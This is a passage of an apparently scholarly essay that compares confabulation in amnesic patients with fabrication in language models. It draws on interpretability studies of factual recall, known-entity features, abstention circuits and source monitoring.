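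*Memory monitoring failure in confabulation* (2010) tested more directly how people check facts. Patients and healthy people judged misleading statements, including one that put Moses on the Ark instead of Noah. (This is the original "semantic illusion", a term Kim and colleagues use instead for a kind of model error.) Participants only had to accept or reject each statement, so they hardly needed to form a cue to search memory, and any extra errors by the patients would suggest a problem at the checking stage.

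The researchers varied how close in meaning the false word was to the right one. Some false words were related to the right one, as Moses is to Noah (both are Old Testament figures associated with water), and others were unrelated. Every group accepted related words more often than unrelated ones. Amnesic patients, whether or not they confabulated, accepted related words more often than healthy people did. Only the confabulating patients were also unusually likely to accept unrelated words.

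The researchers interpret this as support for two checking processes. Presumably, people use a fast sense of rightness to reject "Napoleon took the animals onto the Ark", and need a slower comparison with what they know to reject the same sentence about Moses. General memory trouble makes the slow comparison harder, but confabulating patients seem to have lost the fast rejection as well.

This suggests that the fault also affects how patients handle general facts, even though they mostly don't confabulate about them. Accepting a false statement that someone else has written is different from volunteering one. A model that makes up a court decision is volunteering a false general fact, which most confabulating patients rarely do.

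### Schnider's objection

If confabulation comes from poor control over memory, confabulating patients should do badly on executive tests, which measure mental control. These tests include listing words quickly, switching between tasks and suppressing a habitual response. Schnider objects that patients who act on their confabulations have done no worse on such tests than other patients with equally severe amnesia.

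His laboratory's evidence is slightly more mixed than that. In 2012, Nahum and colleagues found that patients who acted on confabulations were slower at switching than the others, but the switching test did not help to distinguish the groups once the face task and delayed recall were taken into account. In unmatched groups of patients, by contrast, researchers have often found that confabulation goes with poor executive scores, and the two sometimes improve together.

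In *The role of executive functioning in spontaneous confabulation* (2004), Nys and colleagues complain that most studies use only a few executive tests and then generalise to all executive functions, which is a fair criticism of both sides. A more basic problem with the objection is that a feeling of rightness is supposed to be quick and effortless, so a patient could lose it and still do well on a test of effortful control. Schnider's evidence therefore counts against a general executive deficit but is much less informative about the fast check.

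The same problem weakens a conclusion that Dab, Claes and colleagues draw in *Confabulation with a selective descriptor process impairment* (1999). They describe a woman who confabulated but scored normally on several executive tests. They infer that confabulation does not require a fault in verification, and suggest that in her case the fault was in how she framed and searched for memories. But normal executive scores do not show that her fast check was normal.

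*Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* (2017) proposes another way a patient could have working controls and still confabulate. People check a memory when they are uncertain or when two memories compete. If a false memory comes to mind with no competing memory, the patient feels no doubt and so has no reason to check it, even though they still can. The researchers reached this view because their patients improved within three weeks, which seemed too fast for the repair of a destroyed process. The inference is reasonable, but it depends on an assumption about how quickly brains recover.

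The patient M.L. is harder for the theory to explain. According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, Zannino and colleagues found that she did not confabulate more when memories were harder to retrieve. She also added invented features when copying a simple line drawing, a task that requires hardly any memory because the drawing is in plain view. When asked to define words, she gave their origins. Zannino's team concluded that she had a much more general loss of control, which affected her choice of which mental process to use. Her case shows that errors that look like failures of memory checking can have a broader cause, though one patient cannot refute the theory for others.

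The strategic retrieval account has four steps that can each fail, so it can explain almost any pattern of errors after the fact. The Moses experiment is valuable because it separates one step from the others. Researchers can separate steps much more easily in a language model.

### How a model recalls a fact

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), Mor Geva and colleagues traced how GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, both small models even then, recall simple facts. One prompt was "Beats Music is owned by", for which the correct completion is "Apple". To find out how the necessary information moved between tokens, they blocked attention from later tokens to earlier ones in particular layers and measured how much the probability of the right answer fell.

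Recall had three main parts. In the early layers, the model built a representation of the subject. At the last token of "Beats Music", this representation carried many of the company's attributes, including ones irrelevant to the prompt. Meanwhile, information about the relation ("is owned by") reached the last token of the prompt. In later layers, attention heads at the prompt's last token extracted the matching attribute from the subject's representation.

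*Summing Up the Facts* (2024), by Bilal Chughtai, Alan Cooney and Neel Nanda, later complicated this account, finding that several mechanisms contribute to an answer at once and that their effects add up. Given "The Colosseum is in the country of", some components raise the probability of things associated with the Colosseum, including Italy, while others raise the probability of countries in general. Italy becomes the most likely answer because both sets of components raise its probability.

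This allows an answer to go wrong in two main ways. Lei Yu and colleagues found evidence of both in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations* (2024):

- **Weak knowledge of the subject.** The early layers add too little information about the subject, so the later ones have no right attribute to extract. The model still has information about what kind of answer fits. If the Colosseum were an obscure ruin, the components that favour countries would still favour countries, and the model might name a common one.
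- **Wrong extraction.** The subject's representation contains the right attribute, but the attention heads in the later layers fail to select it. A model might know a good deal about a company and still name its founder when asked for its current owner.

The first failure is more like amnesia than confabulation, since the information is missing or faint. It plausibly explains *Varghese*. Models also have features that respond to whether a name is familiar, and these influence whether they answer at all. The second failure is closer to a retrieval problem. In both cases the wrong answer arises before there is anything to check, so neither is a failure to check.

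### Answers that models hold but do not give

If wrong extraction is common, models should contain more right answers than they produce. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (2024), Hadas Orgad and colleagues looked for these answers by training probes to predict from a model's internal activity whether its answer was correct. The probes worked best at the tokens that contained the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, and much less well elsewhere.

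Orgad and colleagues then had the models answer each question many times and used the probe to choose among the answers. The probe helped most on questions where a model did not give the right answer more often than others, including questions where it usually gave the same wrong answer. In those cases the model's activity carried information about the right answer that its most frequent answer did not reflect. But probes trained on one kind of task often did badly on another, so the researchers had not found a single signal of truth that worked across tasks.

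Zorik Gekhman and colleagues gave this idea an exact definition in *Inside-Out* (2025). For a question, they collect right and wrong answers and form every pair of one right answer with one wrong answer. A scoring method's knowledge of the question is the share of pairs in which it ranks the right answer higher:

K = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

K is the share of pairs, each made up of a correct and a wrong answer, in which the correct answer scores higher. It is calculated once from scores that anyone can observe, such as the probability the model gives to each answer, and once from a probe's scores for the model's internal activity. The model counts as having hidden knowledge if the internal K is higher. Suppose a question has four correct wordings and 25 wrong answers, which makes 100 pairs. If the model's probabilities rank 60 pairs correctly and the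 probe ranks 84 correctly, K is 0.60 for the probabilities and 0.84 for the probe, a relative gain of 40 per cent.

That was also the average relative gap in the three open models they tested. For some questions, the probe ranked every right answer above every wrong one, yet the model did not produce a right answer once in 1,000 attempts. Choosing the best of those attempts would therefore still give a wrong answer.

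These results do not quite show that the model knew the answer and withheld it. To score "Hartford", the researchers have to give the model "Hartford", which turns a test of recall into a test of recognition. People recognise far more than they can recall, and recognising a name in a list doesn't mean they were hiding it. The probe also learned from labelled examples, so it may combine information in ways the model never does. Still, the information must be in the model's activity, and better cueing might bring it out.

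More recent work suggests this matters more as models improve. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Nitay Calderon and colleagues sorted facts by whether a model had stored them and whether it could recall them directly, only after written reasoning, or not at all. On their benchmark, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98 per cent of the facts. Many of the models' errors were failures to recall facts they had stored, especially when the facts were rarer or the questions were asked in reverse. For example, a model may be able to name an actor's mother but not name the actor when given the mother's name.

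This makes strategic retrieval more promising for models, because better cueing or searching couldn't help if they fabricated only for lack of knowledge. Their trouble with reverse questions looks very much like a cue failing to retrieve a stored memory, and a person in that position would try another cue.

### Which steps does a model have?

A model that answers at once has little opportunity to try again. In *Hopping Too Late* (2024), Eden Biran and colleagues studied two-step prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". The model must first identify John Lennon and then find his wife, Yoko Ono. It often identifies the first person in the early layers and the second in later ones. If it identifies Lennon too late, the layers that would have supplied his wife's name may already have run.

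To test this, the researchers copied the activity from a later layer back into an earlier one and let the model continue. They tried many pairs of layers, and for up to 66 per cent of the questions that a model had got wrong, at least one pair produced the right answer. Because one success among many attempts was enough, this figure is not the accuracy that a practical remedy would reach. The copying gave the model a second chance to use information it had already retrieved, without supplying the answer. A person searching memory has such chances all the time.

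Written reasoning also gives a model such a chance, because everything it writes becomes part of the text it reads next. In *Thinking to Recall* (2026), Gekhman and colleagues found that reasoning helps models answer simple factual questions that have no steps to work through. Part of the benefit came from the extra computation that generating more tokens provides, regardless of what the tokens mean. Part came from writing down related facts, which made the right answer easier to recall. But when a model invented some of those facts, its final answer was more likely to be wrong.

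The table sets the four steps beside what these studies found.

| Step in a person | In a single pass through the layers | In written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Framing a cue | Partial. The model combines the subject and relation in the prompt, but cannot choose a different cue | Yes. It can restate the question or write down related facts |
| Searching | Partial. It extracts an attribute but has little room for another attempt | Yes. It can try several routes to the answer |
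| Feeling of rightness | A candidate. Probes find a signal related to correctness, but the answer often does not reflect it | The same candidate, and the model may also write expressions of doubt |
| Checking against other knowledge | None established in these studies of recall | Yes, although the facts used for checking may be fabricated too |

The third row is the most interesting and the least certain. Probes read their signal from an answer that is already in the text, much as a feeling of rightness follows a memory that has already come to mind. In people, that feeling leads them to accept the memory or search further. The model's signal would be a counterpart only if it influenced whether the model keeps an answer, which a probe cannot show. None of these experiments provides evidence about whether the model feels anything.

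If the signal in models is a counterpart to the patients' check, it seems to fail differently. The confabulating patients in the Moses experiment apparently lost a check that should have rejected even absurd statements. Many models have the information needed for a check, but it has too little effect on the answer. This is closer to the suggestion that patients' controls are intact but unused, which researchers could only infer from a fast recovery. In a model, researchers can measure the signal, then strengthen it and see whether fabrications become rarer.

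The Moses experiment could help test this. Researchers would start with facts that a model reliably recalls, such as who took the animals onto the Ark, and replace the right name with a close substitute, a more distant one and an unrelated one. The model would judge each statement without writing out its reasoning. The researchers would then suppress the signal their probe had found and repeat the test. They would include true statements to check that the model had not started to agree with everything.

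If the signal works like the check that the patients lost, suppressing it should make the model accept unrelated names more often, while leaving it able to answer "Noah" when asked directly. Letting the model reason in writing should then restore many of the rejections. Gao and colleagues have already made models accept false premises by amplifying H-neurons, so machine-learning researchers would not be surprised if some intervention increased acceptance. The patient studies add the graded set of names and a specific prediction about the most unrelated ones. If acceptance rose equally for close and unrelated names, or if the model also failed to recall Noah, the signal would be a poor match for that check.

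## How a model decides to answer or admit ignorance

A model that fails to recall a fact can still avoid fabricating, because it can abstain. In people, the strategic retrieval account gives a similar job to the feeling of rightness, which leads a person to accept a memory or keep looking. Researchers have begun to trace what tips a model towards answering or abstaining. ("Decides" here means only that the model's processing comes to favour one kind of reply.)

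### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, tested two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 model on facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an entity as known if the model got at least two facts about it right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong, and they dropped the rest.

They then looked for features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a second, simpler network that rewrites each list of the model's internal numbers as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of thousands. They gave each feature a score:

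s = (share of known entities on which it is active) − (share of unknown entities on which it is active)

A feature active on 90 per cent of known entities and 5 per cent of unknown ones would score 0.85, the difference between the two shares. Reversing the subtraction gives high scores to features active mainly on unknown entities. Some features separated known from unknown entities well for all four kinds of entity, and the best were in the middle layers. One is active on "Michael Jordan" and "Yellow Submarine", and another on "Michael Joordan" and "Turquoise Submarine".

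To test whether these features affect the model's replies, the researchers artificially strengthened them, a technique called steering. When they strengthened the unknown-entity feature, the smaller Gemma model declined almost every question, including where the basketball star LeBron James was born. Strengthening the known-entity feature reduced refusals only slightly. In one example, the model had declined to give a birth date for Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. After steering, it called him a professional baseball player born on 1 August 1994. The larger Gemma model and Llama 3.1 8B showed similar but smaller effects. The imbalance between causing and suppressing refusals may not be general, since *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), which tested models including the Polish model Bielik, found that steering could suppress abstention as easily as induce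 it.

The unknown-entity feature also interferes with recall, so it does more than check memory and reject an answer. When Ferrando's team strengthened it, the attention heads that extract facts about a name attended less to that name, even for people the model could normally recall well.

### When "can't answer" is the default

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, found a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They used an invented person, Michael Batkin. When they gave the model the text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", with no conversation around it, it continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked the assistant which sport Batkin plays, its reply was an apology that it could not find a record of him.

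The researchers traced the apology to a group of "can't answer" features. This group is switched on by other features that are active whenever the text is a conversation between a user and an assistant, so the model's default is to decline. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen that default. If the question is about Michael Jordan, features for known entities and known answers suppress the group, and the model replies "Basketball".

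Interventions mostly supported this account. When the researchers strengthened the known-answer features in the Batkin question, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed the same features in the Jordan question, it sometimes replied with words such as "Hypothetical". But strengthening the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. The interventions also had to be very strong compared with the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

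In their example of a natural error, Claude was asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. It gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. Asked the same about Josh Batson, a less well-known researcher and one of the study's authors, it replied that it could not confidently name one. Several known-entity and known-answer features were active for Karpathy, though more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to answer.

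So the model apparently recognised Karpathy's name, which was enough to switch off the default even though it could not recall a paper of his. Once it had started to answer, a well-known paper in his field was a sensible guess.

Errors like the Karpathy answer, which drew on a real association with the subject, are probably a minority. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) sorted Llama 3 8B's answers by how often people view the subject's Wikipedia page. For the most viewed subjects, 14 per cent of answers were wrong but drew on a real association, and another 34 per cent were wrong without one. For the least viewed subjects, the figures were 1 and 94 per cent.

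Not all assistants are inclined to decline by default. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, asked Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, 784 factual questions. It declined 147, all about events after its training cutoff. It never declined an obscure question about earlier events, though it got two-thirds of those wrong. This model answers by default, and a recent date in the question seems to trigger a refusal. Llama 3.2 3B behaved more like Claude and declined 97.5 per cent of the recent-event questions it could not answer correctly. Kazei suggests that the default depends on how developers trained the assistant.

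Kazei also found that a model can begin a refusal and still go on to answer. The Qwen model's refusals nearly always begin with "As of my knowledge cutoff". Pushing its internal activity just before the first word made 97 per cent of its wrong answers open with similar words, but only 30 per cent ended as refusals, and the rest went on to give an answer. Refusals that occur without such a push can also contain fabrications. *PhantomBench* (2026), which asks models about concepts that don't exist, checked 64 replies in which a model abstained and found false information in 17 per cent of them.

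### Early commitment and late correction

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured the balance between answering and abstaining just before a model produces its first word. At that point the model has given every token a raw score, called a logit. If one token's logit is higher than another's by d, it is e^d times as probable. The researchers listed 17 tokens that begin an admission of ignorance, such as "Unfortunately", "Unknown" and "I" (as in "I don't know"). They counted all other tokens as the start of an answer, and defined the commit-abstain margin as:

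Δ = (highest logit of any answering token) − (highest logit of any abstaining token)

The model leans towards answering if Δ is zero or more, and towards abstaining if Δ is negative. The sign of Δ matched the model's choice in its full reply 97.6 per cent of the time.

On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25, so its most likely answering token was about 26 times as probable as its most likely abstaining token. Because each component of a model adds its result to a running total, researchers can split the margin into the components' contributions. The table uses made-up values to show how these contributions could add up to +3.25.

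| Source of the contribution | Contribution | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| Early and middle layers, towards answering | +6.50 | +6.75 |
| Early and middle layers, towards abstaining | −0.75 | +6.00 |
| Late layers, towards answering | +1.50 | +7.50 |
| Late layers, towards abstaining | −4.25 | +3.25 |

In this example, the total had reached +7.50, so the late push of −4.25 was too small to produce an abstention. It would have been enough if the total had been +4.00.

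Nguyen's team studied ten models from five families, with 3 to 14 billion parameters each. They used three kinds of unanswerable question: questions nobody can answer, such as those about unsolved problems; questions about a passage that doesn't contain the answer; and questions that need several documents, one of which is missing.

To find the components responsible, Nguyen and colleagues gave each candidate an adjustable dial that could reduce its output to zero. An automatic procedure set the dials to raise Δ on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones. The researchers then added pressure to turn every dial up in one run and down in another. The dials of most irrelevant components moved with the pressure. The researchers call the components whose dials resisted it the commit-abstain circuit. It contained between 2.0 and 11.8 per cent of a model's components, with a median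 of 5.2 per cent.

On average, models still leaned towards answering on 27 per cent of the unanswerable questions. The rate ranged from 11 per cent for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41 per cent for Gemma 3 4B. But Δ was usually lower for unanswerable questions than for answerable ones, so the models' activity contained information about whether a question was answerable.

The timing may explain why this information often failed to prevent an answer. On unanswerable questions, a model's components pushed it towards answering through the first 80 per cent of its layers, whether it eventually answered or abstained. The total push towards answering then fell sharply if the model abstained, but if it answered, the total kept rising until about 90 per cent of the way through the layers and then fell too little to make it abstain.

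The researchers also amplified the components they had classed as promoting abstention. Amplifying them to up to three times normal strength cut the share of unanswerable questions that models answered from 29.6 to 19.7 per cent, but raised the share of answerable questions that they declined from 32.0 to 41.5 per cent. Some of the unwarranted answers remained even at a thousand times normal strength. Nguyen's team concludes that models commit early and that the late correction is too weak to reverse this.

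Removing components gave less consistent results. As expected, removing those that promote abstention made models answer more on average, with 17.1 per cent of decisions flipping from abstaining to answering and 7.8 per cent flipping the other way. Two models, Llama 3.2 3B and Phi-4 mini, account for the whole difference. In the other eight, the averages are 9.2 and 9.5 per cent respectively. Unexpectedly, removing the components that supposedly promote answering also made models answer more.

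The labels may be part of the problem, because the procedure sorts components by how their contributions differ between answerable and unanswerable questions. A component that pushes towards answering on every question can count as promoting abstention if it pushes harder on the unanswerable ones. The evidence is good for early commitment but weaker for a separate set of late correctors.

The 27 per cent is also not a rate of fabrication. One passage reported that many of the Labour Party's key figures had not returned to the Scottish Parliament. The question asked whose key figures had returned, and Ministral 3B replied, "Labour's key figures did not return." The study counts this as a failure to abstain, but the reply is true and corrects the question's false premise. The circuit also strongly favoured abstaining (−5.22), while the whole model favoured answering (+1.37), so something outside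 the circuit pushed the model towards answering.

Nguyen and colleagues then trained a small classifier that used the contributions of the circuit's components to choose between answering and abstaining. It made the right choice 81.4 per cent of the time, compared with 69.2 per cent for the models' own margins. A classifier trained on the same number of components from outside the circuit was right 69.4 per cent of the time, so the choice of components mattered. An existing method that reads a model's internal activity during its reply reached 79.2 per cent.

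Most of the improvement came from declining fewer answerable questions (12.7 per cent, down from 32.0). Because half the questions were unanswerable, these figures imply that the share of unanswerable questions answered fell only from about 30 to about 25 per cent. The classifier is therefore a modest advance in preventing unwarranted answers. The study also leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions, such as the one about Karpathy's papers.

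### Familiarity taken for knowledge

The known-entity features are closer to what psychologists call the feeling of knowing than to the feeling of rightness. They respond to a name in the question before the model has produced an answer, whereas the feeling of rightness arises after a memory comes to mind. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* notes that people often predict that they will recognise an answer they can't recall. The psychologist Asher Koriat argued that people infer the feeling of knowing from whatever cues come to mind rather than reading it directly from memory. If so, a familiar name could make someone feel that they know an answer they never learned.

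The Karpathy error has this form, and it is the closest match so far between a model's abstention mechanism and a human feeling about memory. *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models* (Fu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) provides more evidence that a model can mistake relevance for knowledge. Fu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B to judge, from 0 to 1, whether it could answer a trivia question, and then put short texts in front of 1,460 questions. Related but false sentences raised its average judgement from 0.60 to 0.77, while its accuracy fell from 40.8 to 39.7 per cent. Unrelated words lowered the judgement to 0.18, although accuracy rose slightly. The researchers note that they did not run the same test before the training, so the training may have created the effect.

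Ordinary assistants show a similar pattern in the confidence they state. In *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026), the stated confidence of GPT-4o, Gemini and Llama depended more on how famous the subject was than on whether the model knew the fact. Claude's depended about equally on both.

Fame does not mislead models in every way, though. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested questions about scientists that had a right and a wrong candidate. Every model made fewer errors when the wrong candidate was the more famous one, the opposite of what would be expected if models simply favoured famous names. One version of Claude was wrong 17 per cent of the time in those cases and 34 per cent otherwise. However, those questions varied the fame of a possible answer, whereas the Karpathy error depends on the fame of the person in the question.

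To show that familiarity causes such errors, researchers would have to vary it separately from knowledge. This is hard to do with real people because models usually know more about famous ones. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) offers a solution. The study trained existing models further on text about 100 invented people, controlling how often each person appeared with each fact. A similar study could use four kinds of invented people.

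| | The fact is in the training text | The fact is not in the training text |
|---|---|---|
| The name appears often | The model should answer correctly | The model should abstain, but familiarity may lead it to fabricate |
| The name appears rarely | The model should answer correctly, but may abstain needlessly | The model should abstain |

A test of whether familiarity with a name leads a model to answer without knowing the fact requested would need training text that states the fact equally often for common and rare names. The extra text about common names would have to cover other topics. If familiarity has this effect, the model should fabricate more often for common names than for rare ones when the fact is missing.

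Researchers could then set the known-entity features for the common names to the levels they recorded for the rare ones, which would keep the intervention within the model's normal range. If the model then abstained when it lacked the fact but still answered when it had it, those features would be a cause of the fabrications. If it stopped answering altogether, they would be more like a general switch for answering.

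A further test could show whether a model has something closer to a feeling of rightness. Researchers would keep Karpathy's name in the question and start the model's reply with the title of either a paper he wrote or one he did not. A feeling of rightness should respond to the difference between the papers, which a feature that responds only to his name could not do.

Even if all this worked, it would show only that models mistake familiarity for knowledge. To connect the finding with clinical confabulation, researchers would need to show that confabulating patients make the same mistake more often than other patients. The question about Princess Lolita doesn't test this, because nobody has heard of her. A better question would ask for a fact the patient never learned about someone familiar, such as the name of Prince Charles's first geography teacher. If confabulating patients have lost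 a check that normally stops people from mistaking familiarity for knowledge, they should invent a name more often than equally amnesic patients who do not confabulate.

Existing evidence offers little support for the idea that familiarity with a subject leads patients to confabulate about it. Mexico is a familiar country, but patients generally don't invent a name when asked who was its president in 1975. The effect might be easier to find in questions about patients' own lives, where nearly every person and place is familiar.

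### A check added by training and a check lost to injury

The two cases differ mainly in their history. Before he fell ill, C could presumably tell how long he had been somewhere, and he then lost this ability. Claude 3.5 Haiku guessed from the start, as it does in the pickleball answer, where it simply continues a text. Its developers later trained the assistant to abstain. A model's fabrication is therefore often a case that this training failed to cover, and there may be no damaged part to look for.

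Ferrando and colleagues infer that assistant training took an existing ability to recognise names and connected it to a new response, refusal. They found their features with tools made for the base version of Gemma, before assistant training, yet the same features also controlled refusals in the finished assistant.

Other features seem to appear only with assistant training. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) used a tool that compares a base model with the assistant made from it. One feature it found only in the assistant is strongly active when a user asks for the current price of gold, which the model cannot look up, but inactive when the user asks what determines the price.

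Models can also lose a check that once worked, and these cases make a fairer comparison with patients. *SEAT* (2025) found that ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further on new material, can make it answer confidently where it used to abstain. Fu and colleagues saw a similar loss when they taught models new facts. Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy rose from 39 to 51 per cent, but its ability to tell which questions it could answer fell from 0.739 to 0.519, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Six of the seven models they tested lost some of this ability, though most lost much less.

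This resembles the finding that severe amnesia and confabulation can occur separately, since in both cases the contents of memory and the ability to judge them can change independently. The causes are quite different, though. The model's judgement got worse because it had learned something, and some further training on judging its own answers raised the score to 0.790 while preserving nearly all the new knowledge. To study how a model loses its check on its own answers, researchers should probably start with a model that abstains well, fine-tune it until it stops abstaining, and compare the two versions, because a base model that has never learned to abstain has no such check to lose.

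### What lesions and interventions can prove

Brain lesions are accidental, permanent and usually large, and they can cut fibres that only pass through the damaged area. When researchers intervene on a model, they choose what to change, can undo the change and can often confine it to one feature.

If confabulation regularly follows damage to one area but not similar damage elsewhere, then something in or passing through that area is probably necessary for distinguishing memory from reality. Lesions can also show that two abilities are separable, as they did in the woman with the suitcase and the woman with the 37 false words, but they cannot show what the missing tissue used to compute. The damage also doesn't seem to be enough to cause lasting confusion, since only a minority of people with typical orbitofrontal damage develop it.

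Ferrando's team tested the unknown-entity feature in Gemma by strengthening it and by removing it, a pair of tests that researchers cannot run on patients. Strengthening the feature made Gemma refuse almost every time, which shows that it can be enough to cause a refusal. When the team removed the feature's direction from the model's weights, Gemma refused much less often, which shows that many refusals depend on it.

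An intervention can still mislead if it is so large that it has effects the feature never has in normal use, much as a large lesion may cause symptoms that have little to do with the region a neurologist is studying. Ferrando's team steered with about twice the strength of all the activity already present at that point in the model, so their results may include such effects. Kazei got refusal openings with pushes no larger than the existing activity, and random pushes of the same size made almost no difference. This is better evidence that the direction of the push mattered and not just its strength.

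But even a well-controlled intervention may not reveal the mechanism a model normally uses. Kazei found three directions in the Qwen model's internal activity, at angles of 50 to 81 degrees to one another, that each made it start to decline. Forcing the reply to begin with the usual words of a refusal, without changing the internal activity directly, led to a refusal about as often. The success of one intervention therefore shows that it can cause a behaviour, but not that the behaviour usually arises that way.

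Clinical researchers have an advantage here because patients' confabulations arise without anyone setting out to produce them. An equivalent study of a model would collect fabrications from normal use, return the suspected features to their levels when the model abstains, and count how many of the fabrications disappear. The Karpathy test comes closest, but it covers a single question, and the model refused only after the researchers suppressed the features heavily.

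## Source monitoring: telling where information came from

A patient can remember something correctly and still be wrong about where it came from. Psychiatric Times quotes one of Schnider's patients, a 62-year-old woman who had had a stroke. She recognised her examiner and told him that they had done physiotherapy together that morning and then worked on the computer, where he had shown her a camel made of dots. She had had physiotherapy that morning, but with someone else. She had also had computer training, but not that morning and never with him. The camel came from a perception test two weeks earlier. She had invented very little, but she had attached true memories to the wrong people and occasions.

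Source monitoring is the process of judging where a memory came from, and some psychologists attribute confabulation to its failure. Language models can fail in a similar way, for instance by treating a claim they made up earlier in a conversation as something the user told them. But "source" can mean several things for a model, and the clinical research is more relevant to some of them than to others.

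### Memories without labels

In 1981, Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed an account of reality monitoring, which is how people tell things they have perceived from things they have imagined. On their account, people infer a memory's source from its qualities, because the memory has no label for its source. Memories of real events tend to contain more sights and sounds and more about the time and place, while memories of imagined events tend to contain more traces of the mental effort that produced them, such as searching for an idea or choosing between two.

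Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993), in *Source Monitoring*, extended the account to other kinds of source, such as which of two people made a remark. They used it to discuss mistaken eyewitnesses and cryptomnesia, in which someone mistakes another person's idea for their own. An Encyclopedia.com entry, also called *Source Monitoring*, gives the example of someone wondering whether they took their medication or only thought about taking it. If they remember the taste of the pill, they will probably conclude that they took it. They could also reason it out by counting the remaining pills, but people mostly rely on the quick impression.

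That impression is misleading when an imagined event has the qualities of a real one. In a 1979 experiment, Johnson and colleagues showed people some pictures more often than others and asked them to imagine the pictures a varying number of times. The more often people had imagined a picture, the more often they thought they had seen it, and the effect was larger in those with vivid mental imagery. People can also mistake a thought for something they perceived when the thought took little effort. After studying "bed", "rest" and "tired", they may wrongly remember "sleep" because the word came to mind by itself and left little trace of having been thought up.

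### Confused sources in patients

A patient whose source monitoring has failed might mistake a daydream, a wish or a television programme for something that happened to them. Some confabulations look like this. Schnider reports that confabulating patients may remember experiencing events that they have only talked about.

The main objection is that patients who do not confabulate also get sources wrong. Amnesia alone could cause such errors, because a faint memory has few qualities that could indicate its source. In 1997, Johnson and two colleagues compared GS, who confabulated after an aneurysm ruptured, with patients who had frontal damage but did not confabulate. The other patients had trouble with sources too. The researchers suggested that GS confabulated because of a combination of poor source monitoring, a vivid imagination and difficulty retrieving memories of his own life.

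That explanation makes poor source monitoring one factor among several, and may still overstate its role. Psychiatric Times describes a study by Dalla Barba and colleagues of people with Alzheimer's disease who gave provoked confabulations. Patients with worse source monitoring did not confabulate more. Schnider adds that source tests do not predict which patients will act on their confabulations. Such tests require conscious effort and activate the upper, outer part of the frontal lobes, not the orbitofrontal region damaged in these patients.

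Schnider also thinks the tests measure the wrong thing, since his patients' problem is sensing whether a memory applies now, rather than working out which past episode it belongs to. The retired psychiatrist who kept leaving her therapy sessions could have correctly identified where her memories came from and still gone looking for her patients.

The negative evidence has a gap, though, because source tests often require patients to remember which list a word was on or who said it, and a patient could fail at that and still know a daydream from a real event. A stronger test of the theory would have patients do some simple actions, imagine doing others and later say which were which. If the theory is right, confabulating patients should mistake more of the imagined actions for real ones than equally amnesic patients who do not confabulate.

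### Which document a fact came from

For a model, "source" can mean the training document that supplied a fact. Ordinary pretraining does little to make a model keep this information, because the loss does not depend on which document a token came from. A model can often name the author of a famous quotation, but only because the name and the quotation appear together in many texts, and it has not learned which texts those were.

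Developers can add source information during training. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models* (2024), Muhammad Khalifa and colleagues attached an identifier to each training document and taught the model to give the right identifier with its answer. This worked on synthetic documents and hardly affected how well the model predicted text. However, the model learned to link facts to identifiers only when the training data included varied versions of the documents. Tracing a fact through trillions of tokens of web text is a harder problem. A model trained this way could also fabricate an identifier, just as ChatGPT fabricated a citation for *Varghese*.

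Most people who know that Canberra is the capital of Australia cannot say where they learned it, and such forgetting is normal. A model's inability to name the document behind a true statement is therefore not evidence that it resembles a confabulating patient.

### Weights or context window

In another sense, the source of an answer is either the knowledge stored in the model's weights or the text in its context window. Researchers study which one a model uses by making the two disagree. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (2023), Qinan Yu, Jack Merullo and Ellie Pavlick told small models that the capital of Poland was London and asked them for the capital. Some attention heads raised the probability of "Warsaw" and others raised the probability of "London". By changing the strength of a single head, the researchers could make a model give the answer from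 the context window up to 88 per cent of the time.

In *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024), Julian Minder and colleagues gave models a false statement, such as that Paris is in England, and told them to answer either as if it were true or from what they had learned in training. Models fine-tuned on this task followed the instruction 85 to 95 per cent of the time. In each model, one direction in the activity of one layer indicated which source the model was using, and pushing the activity along that direction switched it to the other. The same direction worked in versions of the models that had not been fine-tuned on the task.

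So the information exists inside the model, and researchers can change the answer by changing it. Neither experiment shows that a model can report which source it used. An assistant that says "according to your document" may be giving a fact from its weights.

Psychiatric Times describes what looks like the same error in people with Alzheimer's disease. When told to remember a story called "Goldilocks and the Four Bears", they often retell it with the usual three. For these patients, both versions of the story are memories, and the older one is much stronger. A model that makes this mistake still has the exact text about four bears in its context window. The nearest human case is someone who answers from memory with the book open on the table. That person has failed to consult the book, not confused where a memory came from. The distinction between weights and context window therefore has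 no real counterpart in human source monitoring, and researchers can study it without the clinical theory, as these two groups did.

### Who said what

The third meaning is closest to reality monitoring. It concerns whether a word in the conversation came from the user or from the model.

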